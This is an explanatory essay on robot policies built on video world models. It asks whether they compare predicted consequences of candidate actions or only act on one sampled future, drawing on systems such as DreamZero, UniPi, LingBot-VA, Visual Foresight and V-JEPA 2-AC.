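# Do robot policies built on video world models plan, or only act on a predicted future?

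## Robot policies built on video models

A robot policy is a program that turns readings from a robot's cameras and joint sensors into motor commands. Since about 2023, researchers have built some of these policies from video generators, which are large neural networks that produce a clip from a picture and a line of text. They train the generator further on recordings of robots at work until it predicts what the camera will see next and outputs the commands for the next stretch of movement. Such a policy is called a world action model, or WAM.

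In a hypothetical example, a WAM controls a robot arm at a kitchen table and is instructed to "pick up the mug". The arm can reach the mug by a clear route on the right or by a route on the left, where it would knock over a full glass of water. The robot goes right and avoids the glass.

Two different computations could have produced that movement. The system may have predicted the outcome of each route, scored the spill as worse, and therefore chosen the other route, which would be planning. Or it may have generated a single video of an arm lifting a mug, which showed a right-hand reach because most of its training examples did, and then output commands to match. In that case, it would only be acting on a predicted future. Someone watching the arm couldn't tell which had happened. The question is which computation a WAM performs and what experiment would show it.

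### Learning from demonstrations

These policies learn mainly by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and motor commands. Each recording is called a demonstration. Training then adjusts the network until, given a recorded image and the instruction, it outputs commands like the person's. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the result as p(a | o, l), the probability of each action a given the observation o and the instruction l. This formula has no term for how bad it would be to spill a glass. If the demonstrators steered around the glass, the policy will tend to do the same, but training doesn't require it to represent the reason for the detour.

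Most policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of commands that the robot executes before the next prediction. Hou and colleagues explain that chunks keep the movement coherent and limit how much small errors compound. But the robot acts on old information during a chunk, so if someone slides a glass into its path halfway through, the arm still executes the remaining commands.

Demonstrators also differ from one another. If half of them go around the left side of a box and half around the right, a network that outputs one best guess can output the average of the two paths, which runs straight into the box. This is one reason many recent policies use generative models, which can return either path without blending the two.

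### How denoising works

The generative models in question are diffusion and flow models, which turn random noise into a video or an action chunk in a series of steps. That process is denoising. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, set out the flow version. During training, a computer takes a real clip y, compressed into a list of numbers, and mixes it with random noise ε:

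y^τ = (1 − τ) y + τ ε

Here τ is the noise level, 0 for the clean clip and 1 for pure noise. The network receives the mixture and learns to output ε − y, the direction from the clip to the noise. To generate a new clip, the computer starts from pure noise and repeatedly steps in the opposite direction.

For example, if a single number has a clean value of 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the mixture at τ = 0.5 is 0.2 and the correct output is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Stepping from τ = 0.5 down to τ = 0 gives 0.2 + (0 − 0.5) × (−1.2) = 0.8, the clean value. One step is enough here only because the output is exact. A real network receives only the mixture, which many different clips could have produced. Its output points towards the average of those clips, so generation takes several steps (ten in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues).

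An action chunk is also a list of numbers, and the same procedure produces it. In a WAM, generating the video takes most of the compute because the video contains far more numbers than the chunk, so some designs skip this step at run time.

The model samples its output, so the same image and instruction may produce a left-hand reach with one draw of noise and a right-hand reach with another. Both are likely continuations of the scene, and no step of the denoising compares the two.

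### Why start from video

The main alternative to a WAM is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that is first trained on images paired with text, then trained to map camera images and an instruction directly to actions. In *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) say the weakness of VLAs is that they perform worse in scenes their training data did not cover. They list seven WAMs, all built on existing video generators, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

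Videos contain a lot of purposeful movement, so a generator that has learned to continue them may need less robot data to connect an instruction with a physical change. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a technical post on WAMs, presents this advantage as a hypothesis that still lacks clean matched comparisons. It also includes a small, informal trial in which Google's video generator Veo 3.1 was given one frame of a robot in front of a toaster and had to show the arm pushing the lever and then picking up an orange. The motion was smooth and in the right order, but the lever never went fully down, and the robot's two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand. This suggests that Veo can predict how such scenes usually go but is poor at predicting what this particular arm would do to the lever.

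### Three things a model can learn

Write v for the future video. A model trained on robot recordings can then learn at least three different conditional distributions:

- p(v | o, l): what the camera will probably see, given the present image and the instruction.
- p(a | o, v): which action fits a given future. This is inverse dynamics, working out the action that leads from one state to another.
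- p(v | o, a): what would follow from a given action. A model of this kind is an action-conditioned world model.

Suppose that 100 people demonstrate the mug task, and all 100 recordings go into the training data. Ninety people go right, and ten go left and knock over the glass. A perfect model of the first distribution generates a clean reach to the right nine times in ten and a spill one time in ten. A perfect model of the second generates the matching commands. A robot that uses both models therefore knocks over the glass in one trial out of ten. In those trials, the video correctly shows the glass falling, and the robot still carries out the motion.

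The third distribution, p(v | o, a), predicts a spill given the left-hand commands and no spill given the right-hand ones. If the system also has a scorer, a function that rates outcomes, and executes the better-scoring option, it goes right every time. Only this distribution predicts what would happen if the robot took a given action. The first doesn't take an action as input, and the second takes an outcome and predicts the commands that would bring it about.

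Many WAMs learn video and action together, as one joint distribution, and the rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

p(v, a | o, l) = p(v | o, l) · p(a | o, v, l) = p(a | o, l) · p(v | o, a, l)

So a perfect joint model of video and action contains the answer to the "what if" question, and Hou and colleagues treat policies, video predictors and inverse dynamics as different queries of one idealised distribution. Some systems make these queries available separately. *Unified World Models*, as *HWAM* (2026) describes it, gives video and action separate noise levels, so that one network can serve as a policy, a video generator, or a forward or inverse dynamics model. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that can generate video first, action first, both jointly, or either alone.

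Even if the model could predict where the other route would have led, a policy that samples one video and one action chunk together doesn't make that prediction. The data also limits what the model can predict. If all 100 demonstrators had gone right, the recordings would contain no reaches by the left-hand route, and any prediction about one would rest on generalisation from other footage.

Hou and colleagues count a language instruction as a high-level action, and NVIDIA's glossary likewise includes language as a possible "action abstraction" for a world model. By that definition, p(v | o, l) already predicts the result of an action. But the instruction "pick up the mug" is the same for the route that causes a spill and the one that doesn't, so it can't distinguish between them. To choose between routes, the robot needs a model that takes the movement itself as input. Another survey, *World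 Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), makes the related point that a generator of plausible futures may fail as a world model for manipulation if its predictions do not match the robot's actions.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a few shared test suites, nearly all of them run in simulation. They measure success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task.

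*LIBERO* (2023) is the most common benchmark. Researchers generally use four of its suites, each with ten tasks for a single simulated arm and 40 to 50 demonstrations per task. The suites vary the layout, the objects, the goal and the length of the task. The test scenes resemble the training scenes, so the benchmark tests policies in distribution, and strong policies now score close to the maximum.

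*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of LIBERO built from the same tasks. It varies seven things: the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the layout of the objects. A policy usually trains only on LIBERO and is then tested on 10,030 altered episodes, so the test is out of distribution. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the policy ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of trials on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus.

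RoboCasa-GR1 consists of 24 tabletop tasks for a simulated humanoid with dexterous hands. In 18 of them the robot rearranges objects, according to *GR00T N1* (2025), and in the other six it puts something into a cabinet, drawer or microwave and closes it. The benchmark remains hard even with 1,000 demonstrations per task, the number *UniFlowWAM* (2026) gives. The best of twelve models that *Decoupling Intention from Trajectory* (2026) compared in August averaged 62.6%.

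*RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) covers 50 two-armed tasks across five simulated robots, and can randomise clutter, lighting, background, table height and the wording of instructions. *DROID* (2024) is a dataset of 76,000 demonstrations on real robots, totalling 350 hours, from 564 scenes.

A policy can score high on any of these benchmarks with very little understanding of the task. When Fei and colleagues changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, with both in the scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original action. These were mostly VLAs, so the result does not apply directly to WAMs, but it shows that a policy can look competent on LIBERO while replaying a trained movement.

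### The claim that WAMs simulate consequences

World action models (WAMs) are often described as doing more than predicting. In their July 2026 tutorial, *From World Models to World Action Models*, Zhang, Zeng and Zhang write that a WAM "explicitly reasons about how actions transform the world". But their formula for a WAM, the joint distribution p(v, a | o, l), has no action as an input, and they add that a WAM need not contain a separate world model at run time.

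The press has adopted the stronger reading. The Decoder's headline is *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*, but the article also reports that the field has no metric for whether the predicted future and the executed movement are causally consistent. Techno-Science published *This AI allows a robot to anticipate the consequences of its movements* in French on 31 August 2026. The article is about ForeWAM, which computes its action directly from the current image and an instruction, with the help of an internal representation of possible changes.

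The claim may well be true in a modest sense. If a WAM's video and action fit together, the video shows roughly what the chosen action will do. But that doesn't establish whether the system chose the action because of what the video shows, which matters most when a danger appears that was not in any demonstration.

Suppose that in the table example, every demonstration took place without a glass on the table, and most took the left-hand route because it is shorter, but today the glass is there. A system that compares routes could still avoid it if the predictor got the spill right and the scorer counted a spill as bad. The predictor might manage this from ordinary footage of things falling over. A policy that fits its action to one generated video can't be relied on to avoid the glass in this way. It might take the right-hand route if people in its pretraining footage usually reach around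 glasses, or it might go left as the demonstrators did. Penalizing spills more heavily would not change its choice, because it has no scorer.

Developers can test a system that compares outcomes by checking, for each danger on a list, whether the predictor predicts it and the scorer penalises it. This requires no new demonstrations. If a policy only fits its actions to a predicted future, the most direct way to address a danger is to collect demonstrations of people avoiding it, which works only for dangers somebody has thought of.

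## Acting on a predicted future

A future-conditioned policy is a policy whose action depends on a predicted future, but which never compares that future with the futures of other actions. At each step it draws one future video v̂, given the observation o and the instruction l, and then draws an action chunk to fit it:

v̂ ~ p(v | o, l), then a ~ p(a | o, v̂, l)

A policy is future-conditioned only if its action depends on the predicted future v̂, so that changing v̂ while keeping the image and instruction fixed changes the commands. A policy that generates a video but issues the same commands whatever the video shows isn't future-conditioned. A system that generates ten futures and executes the one with the best score isn't a future-conditioned policy either, because it compares candidates.

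Averaging over all the futures the policy might draw gives its overall behaviour:

π(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) p(a | o, v, l) dv

If both models fit the same recordings perfectly, the right-hand side equals p(a | o, l), the distribution of the demonstrators' actions. So a perfect future-conditioned policy behaves exactly like a perfect imitator that chooses actions without predicting video. Predicting video first can still help in practice, because real models are imperfect and the video model can learn from far more footage than the action model.

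### Generating a video first

*Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang et al., 2023) introduced this design with a system named UniPi. A video diffusion model receives the current camera image and a text instruction, and generates a few widely spaced frames of the robot completing the task. A further pass fills in the frames between them. A small inverse dynamics network then computes the command for each step from the frames. In all the experiments, the robot executed the whole sequence without using new camera images, which saved computation.

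In one experiment, Du and colleagues tested UniPi on a simulated arm that had to paint a white block by dropping it into a bowl, then put it where the instruction said. They trained the video model on 200,000 videos from a scripted agent and held back 30% of the instructions for testing. On the unseen instructions, UniPi completed 60.1% of the simple placements and 46.1% of those that specified a relation, such as left of another block. The best of the four baselines reached 13.2% and 9.6%.

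Du and colleagues call the video generator a planner, yet they also write that their formulation "bypasses reward design, state extraction and explicit planning". The text instruction replaces the reward function. It describes the goal but gives no score for how well a particular video meets it. They also describe an optional learned image classifier that steers generation towards videos with a desired property. With a classifier that penalised spills, UniPi would generate fewer left-hand reaches in the mug example. That would be a mixed case, because a preference about outcomes would influence which video is generated, but the system still wouldn't compare two futures.

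Generating a full video at every step is slow. *mimic-video* (Pai, Achenbach and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of that delay by stopping the denoising early in a video generator with 2 billion parameters. It passes the activations of one of the generator's middle layers to a separate action decoder, which denoises the action chunk completely. By default, the method doesn't denoise the video at all. It puts pure noise where the future frames belong and runs that noise through the layers once to get the activations.

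That default setting produces no video to inspect, and arguably no single future either. A generator given only noise points towards the average of the possible clips, so its activations probably carry a blend of what tends to happen next. Zhang and colleagues warn in their tutorial that features of this kind may not reveal whether a policy uses information about the future or only exploits correlations with the task. Whether mimic-video's default setting meets the definition therefore depends on what the activations encode.

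Pai and colleagues also gave the decoder activations from the recorded future of an expert demonstration instead of a predicted one, and the policy succeeded almost every time. This suggests that recovering the commands is easier than predicting the right future. In the mug example, the video model would mostly determine the route.

### One control cycle of DreamZero

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, present DreamZero, a WAM from NVIDIA with 14 billion parameters. They write its joint distribution as video prediction multiplied by inverse dynamics, but a single network does both jobs. During training, the computer adds the same level of noise to a stretch of video and to the matching commands, and the network learns to clean up both at once. On the two-armed AgiBot G1 robot, a control cycle runs as follows:

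1. The computer joins the images from the robot's cameras into one frame and compresses it. The network receives this frame, the instruction, the robot's joint readings and a memory of earlier frames that covers up to about six seconds.
2. The computer draws one set of random numbers. Some of them are the starting point for the video and the rest are the starting point for the action chunk.
3. The network denoises the two together in 16 steps. A shortcut that reuses earlier outputs cuts the number of full network passes to about four. The result is a video of the next 1.6 seconds and 48 commands for the same period.
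4. A filter smooths the commands, and the robot executes them at 30 per second. Meanwhile the computer is already working on the next chunk from the latest images.
5. The computer compresses the new camera images, stores them in the network's memory in place of the predicted frames, and discards the predicted video.

At each denoising step, the computer runs the network twice, once with the instruction and once without, and uses the difference to make the result follow the instruction more closely. Both passes process the same half-finished video, so this is not a comparison of alternatives.

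A first implementation took 5.7 seconds per chunk. The fastest version, DreamZero-Flash, takes 150 milliseconds on two of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, or about seven cycles per second, so a new chunk can replace the previous 1.6-second chunk long before it ends. It reaches this speed by using a single denoising step. The network therefore receives only noise in place of the future frames, much as in mimic-video's default setting, and the commands cannot depend on a finished video. On a table-clearing task, Ye and colleagues measured 74% average task progress with this version, against 83% for the standard model with four steps. With ten trials each and standard errors of 10 and 6 points, the true gap could be larger or close to zero.

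DreamZero gets feedback by replacing predicted frames with real ones. Suppose the arm is reaching for the mug from the right when someone slides the glass into its path. The next cycle starts from an image that shows the glass in its new place. If the training footage contains detours around glasses, the new video will probably show one, and the robot can correct its course. A VLA can do the same without predicting a future, since it also takes a new image before each chunk. Feedback gives the next prediction a new starting point, but it doesn't compare alternatives, which would take at least two predictions from the same starting point.

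The term "model predictive control" can obscure this difference. Du and colleagues use it for the option of generating new actions after every step. In control engineering, the term normally includes a search over possible actions at each step, and generating a new video doesn't involve such a search. Ye and colleagues contrast DreamZero with world models that need planning or search at run time, and write that WAMs produce their actions "without test-time optimization".

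Repeated cycles can also make a robot look more deliberate than it is. Once the first chunk has moved the arm to the right of the mug, the memory contains images of the arm on that side, and the most likely continuation is that it keeps going that way. The arm then stays on one route from start to finish, even though no cycle compared the two routes.

### Video and action in one sequence

DreamZero denoises video and action side by side. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VA, which puts them in a single chronological sequence: a frame, the four commands that follow it, the next frame, and so on. The model is causal, meaning each new chunk can draw only on what came before it, much as a language model predicts the next word from the preceding ones. It has 5.3 billion parameters, nearly all of them in the video part.

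In each cycle, the network partly denoises the next few frames in three steps. It then denoises the matching commands in ten steps, using the unfinished frames as input. Li and colleagues found that generating the commands doesn't require fully denoised frames, which saves about half of the video denoising. After the robot moves, real images replace the predicted ones. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes a successor model that keeps the causal design but is trained from scratch instead of adapted from an existing video generator.

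LingBot-VA also predicts the effects of the robot's commands, which matters for the question of planning. To save time, the computer works out the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one, so it needs an estimate of where the current chunk will leave the scene. Li and colleagues first let the model continue from its own earlier video, but it tended to carry on with that video and ignore the real images, and the robot drifted off course. They therefore added a step in which the network predicts what will follow from the latest real image and the commands under way.

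That step is a prediction of the form p(v | o, a), so LingBot-VA contains an action-conditioned world model. But the system uses it only for the action the robot is already carrying out. To compare the two routes to the mug, it would have to run the step once with the left-hand commands and once with the right-hand ones before moving, then score the results. The network might be able to make both predictions, but the control loop never runs the step this way.

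### Where the choice happens

In all these designs something settles which way the arm goes. In a flow model with a fixed sequence of steps, the finished video is a function of the noise ε, the image and the instruction:

v̂ = G(ε; o, l)

Training determines the function G, and the random draw of ε then determines which of the two routes to the mug the model generates. Early in denoising, the noisy mixture is compatible with both routes. Each later step makes the sample more like a typical recording, so it moves towards one route.

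A robot can therefore carry out a movement that its own video shows going wrong, as in the one mug trial in ten that ends in a spill. Ye and colleagues report real cases. They instructed the AgiBot to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard, but the generated video showed the robot passing the marker from one hand to the other, and the robot did that. In another trial, a single-armed robot had to open an oven before picking up the bread, but the video showed it picking up the bread first. The robot followed the video and got stuck at the oven because its gripper was full. A scorer that checked each video against the instruction might have rejected both videos. Ye and colleagues trace most of DreamZero's failures to the generated video and expect better video models to give better actions.

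The policy learned from what the demonstrators chose to do, so its behaviour isn't arbitrary, and it may avoid the glass very reliably in scenes like the ones they worked in.

### Learning only from successes

Developers often strengthen this effect by removing failures from the data. Before training on LIBERO, Li and colleagues deleted the unsuccessful demonstrations, as earlier researchers had done. In the mug example, that would remove the recordings with a spill and leave only clean reaches. A policy trained on the rest would go right nearly every time, and an observer might well credit it with foresight. Here the developers did the scoring, once and in advance. (One school of thought, planning as inference, counts generating an action on the condition that the task succeeds as a form of planning.)

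Deleting failed recordings from the training data becomes a problem when someone wants to know what a different action would do. Suppose twenty people try the left-hand route and sixteen of them knock over the glass. If the developers delete those sixteen recordings, four clean ones remain. Even a model that takes the left-hand commands as input and fits the remaining data perfectly will then predict a clean reach every time, although the true rate of spills is 80%. It has learned p(v | o, a, success) instead of p(v | o, a). Adding a scorer afterwards wouldn't help, because the model would only give it futures without a spill.

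Keeping the failures doesn't fully solve the problem. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* that recorded actions alone don't show what the action caused, because something unrecorded may have influenced both the action and the outcome. Perhaps the demonstrators went left only when the glass stood well back on the table, and the camera angle hides that distance. Every left-hand recording then ends well, and the model learns to predict that the route is safe. Wang and colleagues therefore require the model to predict different effects for two commanded actions when their effects really differ, and the predicted difference must match what happens in recordings not used to train it. A convincing video of one successful reach can't show whether a model meets this requirement, and they write that a plausible future "establishes neither faithful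 action control nor decision utility".

The inverse dynamics model is less sensitive than the video model to failures in its training data, because a recording of a spill still shows correctly which commands moved the arm from one position to the next. Du and colleagues note that their inverse dynamics model can learn from a separate, smaller and possibly suboptimal dataset. Failures are therefore useful for training the inverse dynamics model, but they teach the video model to generate failures unless the text marks them as failures.

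*[Blog Notes] A Tale of Two World Models*, a summary of a March 2026 post by the roboticist Anirudha Majumdar, lists the restriction to successes as an advantage of WAMs, because predicting what a successful attempt looks like is easier to learn than predicting the consequences of arbitrary actions. The notes list the unused data as a disadvantage. An action-conditioned world model can learn from failures and from robots that play without a goal, but before a WAM can use such recordings, someone has to work out which task each one accomplished. The notes describe WAMs as behaviour cloning, or plain imitation, with video prediction added to the training.

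### The case for the design

The designers have good reasons for accepting these limits. A pretrained video generator already takes an image and text as input, so they can adapt it to a robot with few changes. It then mostly remains to learn how to turn visible movement into motor commands, which Pai and colleagues argue is far simpler than predicting which of many possible movements comes next. They report that mimic-video needs a tenth as much robot data as a comparable VLA and trains in half the time.

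Ye and colleagues tested DreamZero against two leading VLAs, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. All the models trained on the same 500 hours of AgiBot recordings, and the stronger versions of the VLAs had also trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. The tests used new rooms and objects. On ten familiar tasks, DreamZero averaged 62.2% task progress, a measure that gives credit for partial completion, against 27.4% for the best VLA. On ten tasks absent from the recordings, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it averaged 39.5% against 16.3%. The VLAs often tried to grasp an object regardless of the instruction.

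Full success was much rarer. Ye and colleagues tested a version of DreamZero trained on DROID on a single-armed Franka robot, using 20 tasks whose verbs don't occur in the training data. DreamZero completed nine of 40 trials (22.5%), while the VLAs completed three and five. That is a real advance over the VLAs, but DreamZero still failed most of the trials.

The design can also learn from video without recorded motor commands. Ye and colleagues added 12 minutes of video of people performing nine of the new tasks, and DreamZero's average progress on them rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. With 20 minutes of video from a different robot, it rose to 55.4%. Each average has a standard error of between 8 and 10 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. An imitation policy that learns only from pairs of images and commands couldn't have used this video directly. In another experiment, half an hour of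 recordings was enough to adapt DreamZero to a new two-armed robot, which could then follow instructions about objects that weren't in those recordings.

LingBot-VA also did well with little data. Li and colleagues gave it 50 demonstrations for each of six real-world tasks, including making breakfast and folding clothes, and it outperformed π0.5 on all six. On RoboTwin 2.0 it succeeded in 92.9% of trials in the standard scenes and 91.6% in the randomised ones, compared with 82.7% and 76.8% for π0.5. The training data included 25,000 demonstrations from randomised scenes, so the 91.6% figure doesn't measure how the policy performs in conditions absent from its training data.

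None of these results requires comparing alternatives. A video generator trained on many videos of people ironing can produce a plausible clip of a robot ironing, and inverse dynamics can turn the clip into commands. This method can handle a new task without evaluating any consequences, and it's probably the main reason DreamZero does better than the VLAs on unfamiliar verbs.

Du and colleagues mention that a person can inspect UniPi's generated video before the robot moves. Someone who saw a glass tip over in the video could stop the arm and request another video, doing by hand the scoring that the system lacks. Nobody can do this at DreamZero's speed of seven chunks per second, and automating it would take a lot of computation. DreamZero already needs two data-centre chips to compute one future at that speed, and generating ten futures per cycle would take roughly ten times the computation.

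## Comparing candidate actions, and letting predicted consequences decide

Some robot systems do generate several futures before they move. They use candidate comparison, which means they propose several actions, score each and execute the best-scoring one. At the kitchen table, such a system would predict that the left-hand reach causes a spill, give that reach a low score and choose the right-hand one.

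The systems in this section have three parts. A proposer supplies candidate actions a₁, …, a_N. A predictor f takes the current observation o and one candidate a, and predicts the outcome f(o, a). A scorer S turns that predicted outcome into a number.

### Best-of-N

The simplest way to combine the three parts is best-of-N:

1. Sample N action chunks from a policy, using different random noise for each.
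2. Predict the outcome of each chunk.
3. Score each predicted outcome.
4. Execute the chunk with the highest score, or the first part of it, and start again from the latest camera image.

A WAM can both propose actions and predict their consequences, because each sample contains a predicted future and the matching commands. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, did this with Cosmos Policy, a WAM. At each decision they drew four samples, scored the predicted images, and executed the first 16 of the best-scoring sample's 32 commands. Other systems use a separate predictor. In Generative Predictive Control, as described in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, a fixed policy proposes short movements and an independently trained action-conditioned world model predicts what each would do.

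The selection rule can also include hard limits. The algorithm in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) simulates every candidate and discards any that would break a safety rule at any point. It then picks the remaining candidate with the highest predicted goal value. If none remains, the agent defers instead of acting. With a rule against spills, a robot running this algorithm would take neither route to the mug if it predicted a spill on both.

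Best-of-N can only choose among the actions the policy proposes. Suppose the demonstrators worked without a glass on the table, and the policy learned to reach left 95% of the time. Four samples would include a reach to the right only 19% of the time, and sixteen samples 56% of the time. When every sample goes left, even a perfect predictor and scorer can't prevent the spill. In practice, extra candidates often help only a little. *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) reports success rates of 33.9% with one candidate, 35.5% with two, 35.8% with three and 36.8% with five.

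### The cross-entropy method and model-predictive control

The cross-entropy method doesn't depend on a policy for its proposals. It starts from a broad range of random actions and narrows the range in rounds:

1. Sample M action sequences from a probability distribution.
2. Predict the outcome of each sequence and score it.
3. Keep the K sequences with the best scores.
4. Fit a new distribution to those K, usually a Gaussian (a bell curve) with the same mean and spread.
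5. Return to step 1 with the new distribution, for a set number of rounds.

Suppose a gripper has to push a block and can move up to 10 cm to the left or right. The first 40 samples cover the whole range, and the ten best are moves of 4 to 8 cm to the right. The next 40 samples cluster around 6 cm to the right, and the ten best of those narrow the range again. A related method, model predictive path integral control, weights every sample by its score instead of discarding most of them. *RoboJEPA* (2026) calls these two methods the "workhorses" of search over large action spaces.

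Robots normally run such a search inside a loop called model-predictive control. The computer searches for the best action sequence over a limited horizon, the robot executes only the first action, the camera takes a new image, and the search starts again. *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (2023) writes the search as one minimisation:

min over a₁, …, a_T of Σᵢ C( f(I_c, a₁:T)ᵢ , I_g )

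Here I_c stands for the latest camera frames, f(I_c, a₁:T)ᵢ for the i-th predicted frame, and I_g for a picture of the goal. C is a cost, a score with the sign reversed, so the computer looks for the lowest value. Searching again at every step keeps prediction errors from building up.

### Deep Visual Foresight

Finn and Levine (2016), in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, were, to their knowledge, the first to use a learned video predictor to make a real robot manipulate objects it had never encountered. They collected 50,000 pushes with ten robot arms, each working over a bin of 10 to 20 objects. They used random movements rather than demonstrations, so no unrecorded factor could influence both the action and its outcome, as can happen when a person demonstrates.

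The model receives the two latest images, the gripper's position and a sequence of future commands, and predicts how each part of the image will move. A user sets a task by clicking a point on an object and then the place where that point should end up. For each candidate sequence, the model computes a probability distribution over the point's final position, and the sequence's score is the probability that the point ends up at the goal.

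Finn and Levine search with the cross-entropy method. Before the first movement, the computer runs four rounds of 40 samples, keeping the best ten from each. After that it has time for only one round of 20 samples, because it issues a new command about every 200 milliseconds. The search looks three steps ahead, or about 800 milliseconds, and considers only sequences that repeat one command for all three steps.

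In tests on pushing tasks with unfamiliar objects, the point started an average of 5.10 pixels from its goal, in images of 64 by 64 pixels. Finn and Levine's method left it an average of 2.52 pixels away, compared with 4.05 for random movements and 3.19 for the best alternative, which moved the gripper along the line from the point's current position to the goal. The lead over the best alternative is suggestive but not large, since the spread in each average was more than a pixel and there were only ten tasks. The robot could also turn an object when the user asked for its two ends to move in opposite directions. To do this, the arm had to find the right place to push, which a rule that only moves the gripper towards the goal would not do.

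The system sometimes failed when the arm passed in front of an object, because the tracking software could shift the marked point from the object onto the arm. The search then found good ways of moving the arm to the goal and left the object behind. The system was still choosing actions by their predicted outcomes, but it was scoring the arm's position instead of the object's.

In *Visual Foresight*, Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018) extended the method and showed that one predictor can work with several ways of scoring its predictions, so the same model can serve different tasks without retraining. One cost measured the distance of marked points from their goals, another also aligned the current image with a goal image, and a third used a classifier trained on a few examples of success. They also warn against the most obvious cost, the pixel-by-pixel difference between the predicted image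 and the goal image. The arm and its shadow fill more of the picture than a small object, so the search tends to match the arm's position in the goal image and ignore the object.

### V-JEPA 2-AC

A modern system of this kind predicts abstract features instead of pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) presents a video model from Meta that learned by predicting the features of missing parts of videos. This model doesn't take a robot's actions as input, so the researchers froze it and trained a second network, with about 300 million parameters, to predict the next frame's features from the current frame, the gripper's state and a proposed movement. The resulting action-conditioned world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned from less than 62 hours of DROID recordings, which included failed attempts and had no task labels.

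The user sets the task with a picture of the goal. V-JEPA 2-AC then gives each candidate sequence â of T actions an "energy", where lower is better:

E(â₁:T) = ‖ P(â₁:T ; s, z) − z_g ‖₁

In this formula, z is the list of features for the current image, s is the gripper's state, P is the predicted list after T actions, and z_g is the list for the goal image. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and goal lists. If there were only two features, with predicted values of 0.2 and 0.9 and goal values of 0.5 and 0.7, the energy would be 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The real lists contain about 360,000 numbers each. The cross-entropy method searches for the action sequence with the lowest energy. The robot executes the first action in that sequence, then plans again.

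The energy depends on the action. In one reaching task, the researchers computed it for a grid of possible movements. The correct movement was 10 cm in one direction, and the lowest energy was at about 5 cm in the same direction. The predictor's error was therefore in the distance, which replanning can correct.

V-JEPA 2-AC controlled Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in DROID, with ten trials per task in each. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, an imitation policy trained on all of DROID, grasped the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 0%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 15% and the box in 10%.

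They also ran the same search with a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos video generator that takes actions as input. With Cosmos, the robot reached the goal position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. Computing each action took four minutes, with 80 samples in each of ten rounds. V-JEPA 2-AC processed ten times as many samples in 16 seconds, so each prediction was about 150 times faster. That is still about a hundred times slower than the fastest version of DreamZero, which computes a whole action chunk in 150 milliseconds, though on much more powerful hardware.

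In the comparison with Cosmos, the search looked only one action ahead. People also did part of the planning. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied two intermediate images as well as the final one, and the system switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked.

At the kitchen table, a search that looks one action ahead could avoid the glass only once the spill was a single action away. The first movement of a left-hand reach doesn't spill anything, so the search would pick whichever movement brings the scene closest to the goal picture. A longer horizon brings a different problem. V-JEPA 2-AC uses the mean of the final Gaussian as its plan, whereas Finn and Levine execute the best sample. If the best samples include reaches on both sides of an obstacle, their mean can run straight through it, along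 a route the system never scored. Further rounds of sampling will usually settle on one side, but they aren't guaranteed to.

### Tree search

The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. A tree search handles this by building sequences one decision at a time. The system proposes a few actions for the current scene, predicts the outcome of each, then repeats the process from each predicted outcome. With three proposals per decision, four decisions give 81 branches. The system scores the branches and executes the first action of the best one. Monte Carlo tree search reduces computation by making most of its predictions along branches that have scored well so far.

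Wang and colleagues describe two examples. WorldPlanner combines Monte Carlo tree search with model-predictive control, and takes its proposals from a diffusion model trained on recordings of unstructured play. In Video Language Planning, a vision-language model proposes text instructions, a text-to-video model predicts the result of each one, and the vision-language model scores those results. Such a system could score "move the glass" followed by "pick up the mug" higher than picking up the mug straight away.

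A more thorough search isn't always better. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* points out that search can amplify a predictor's errors, because it queries the same imperfect predictor repeatedly and keeps whatever scores best. If the predictor wrongly rates one odd movement in a thousand as certain to work perfectly, a search over thousands of movements will probably find it.

*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) shows a small version of this problem. The researchers took recorded actions with known outcomes and looked for slightly different actions that two world models rated as more likely to produce those outcomes. They then executed these alternatives, and on average the results departed from the recorded outcomes in every environment. Some departure is unavoidable when the action is different, but the models had rated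 these alternatives above the actions that produced the recorded outcomes.

### When predicted consequences decide

A system can go through all the steps of a comparison without its predictions making any difference to what it does. Consequence-sensitive planning is therefore a stricter notion. The system picks the candidate with the highest value of S(f(o, a)),

a* = argmaxᵢ S( f(o, aᵢ) )

and it meets two conditions:

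- **Prediction condition.** Hold the scene, the proposals and the goal fixed, and change the predicted outcome of one candidate. This must be able to change the choice in the right direction, so that a candidate can lose its place when its predicted outcome gets worse and win when it gets better.
- **Value condition.** Hold the scene, the proposals and the predictions fixed, and change how S values outcomes. This must also be able to change the choice in the right direction.

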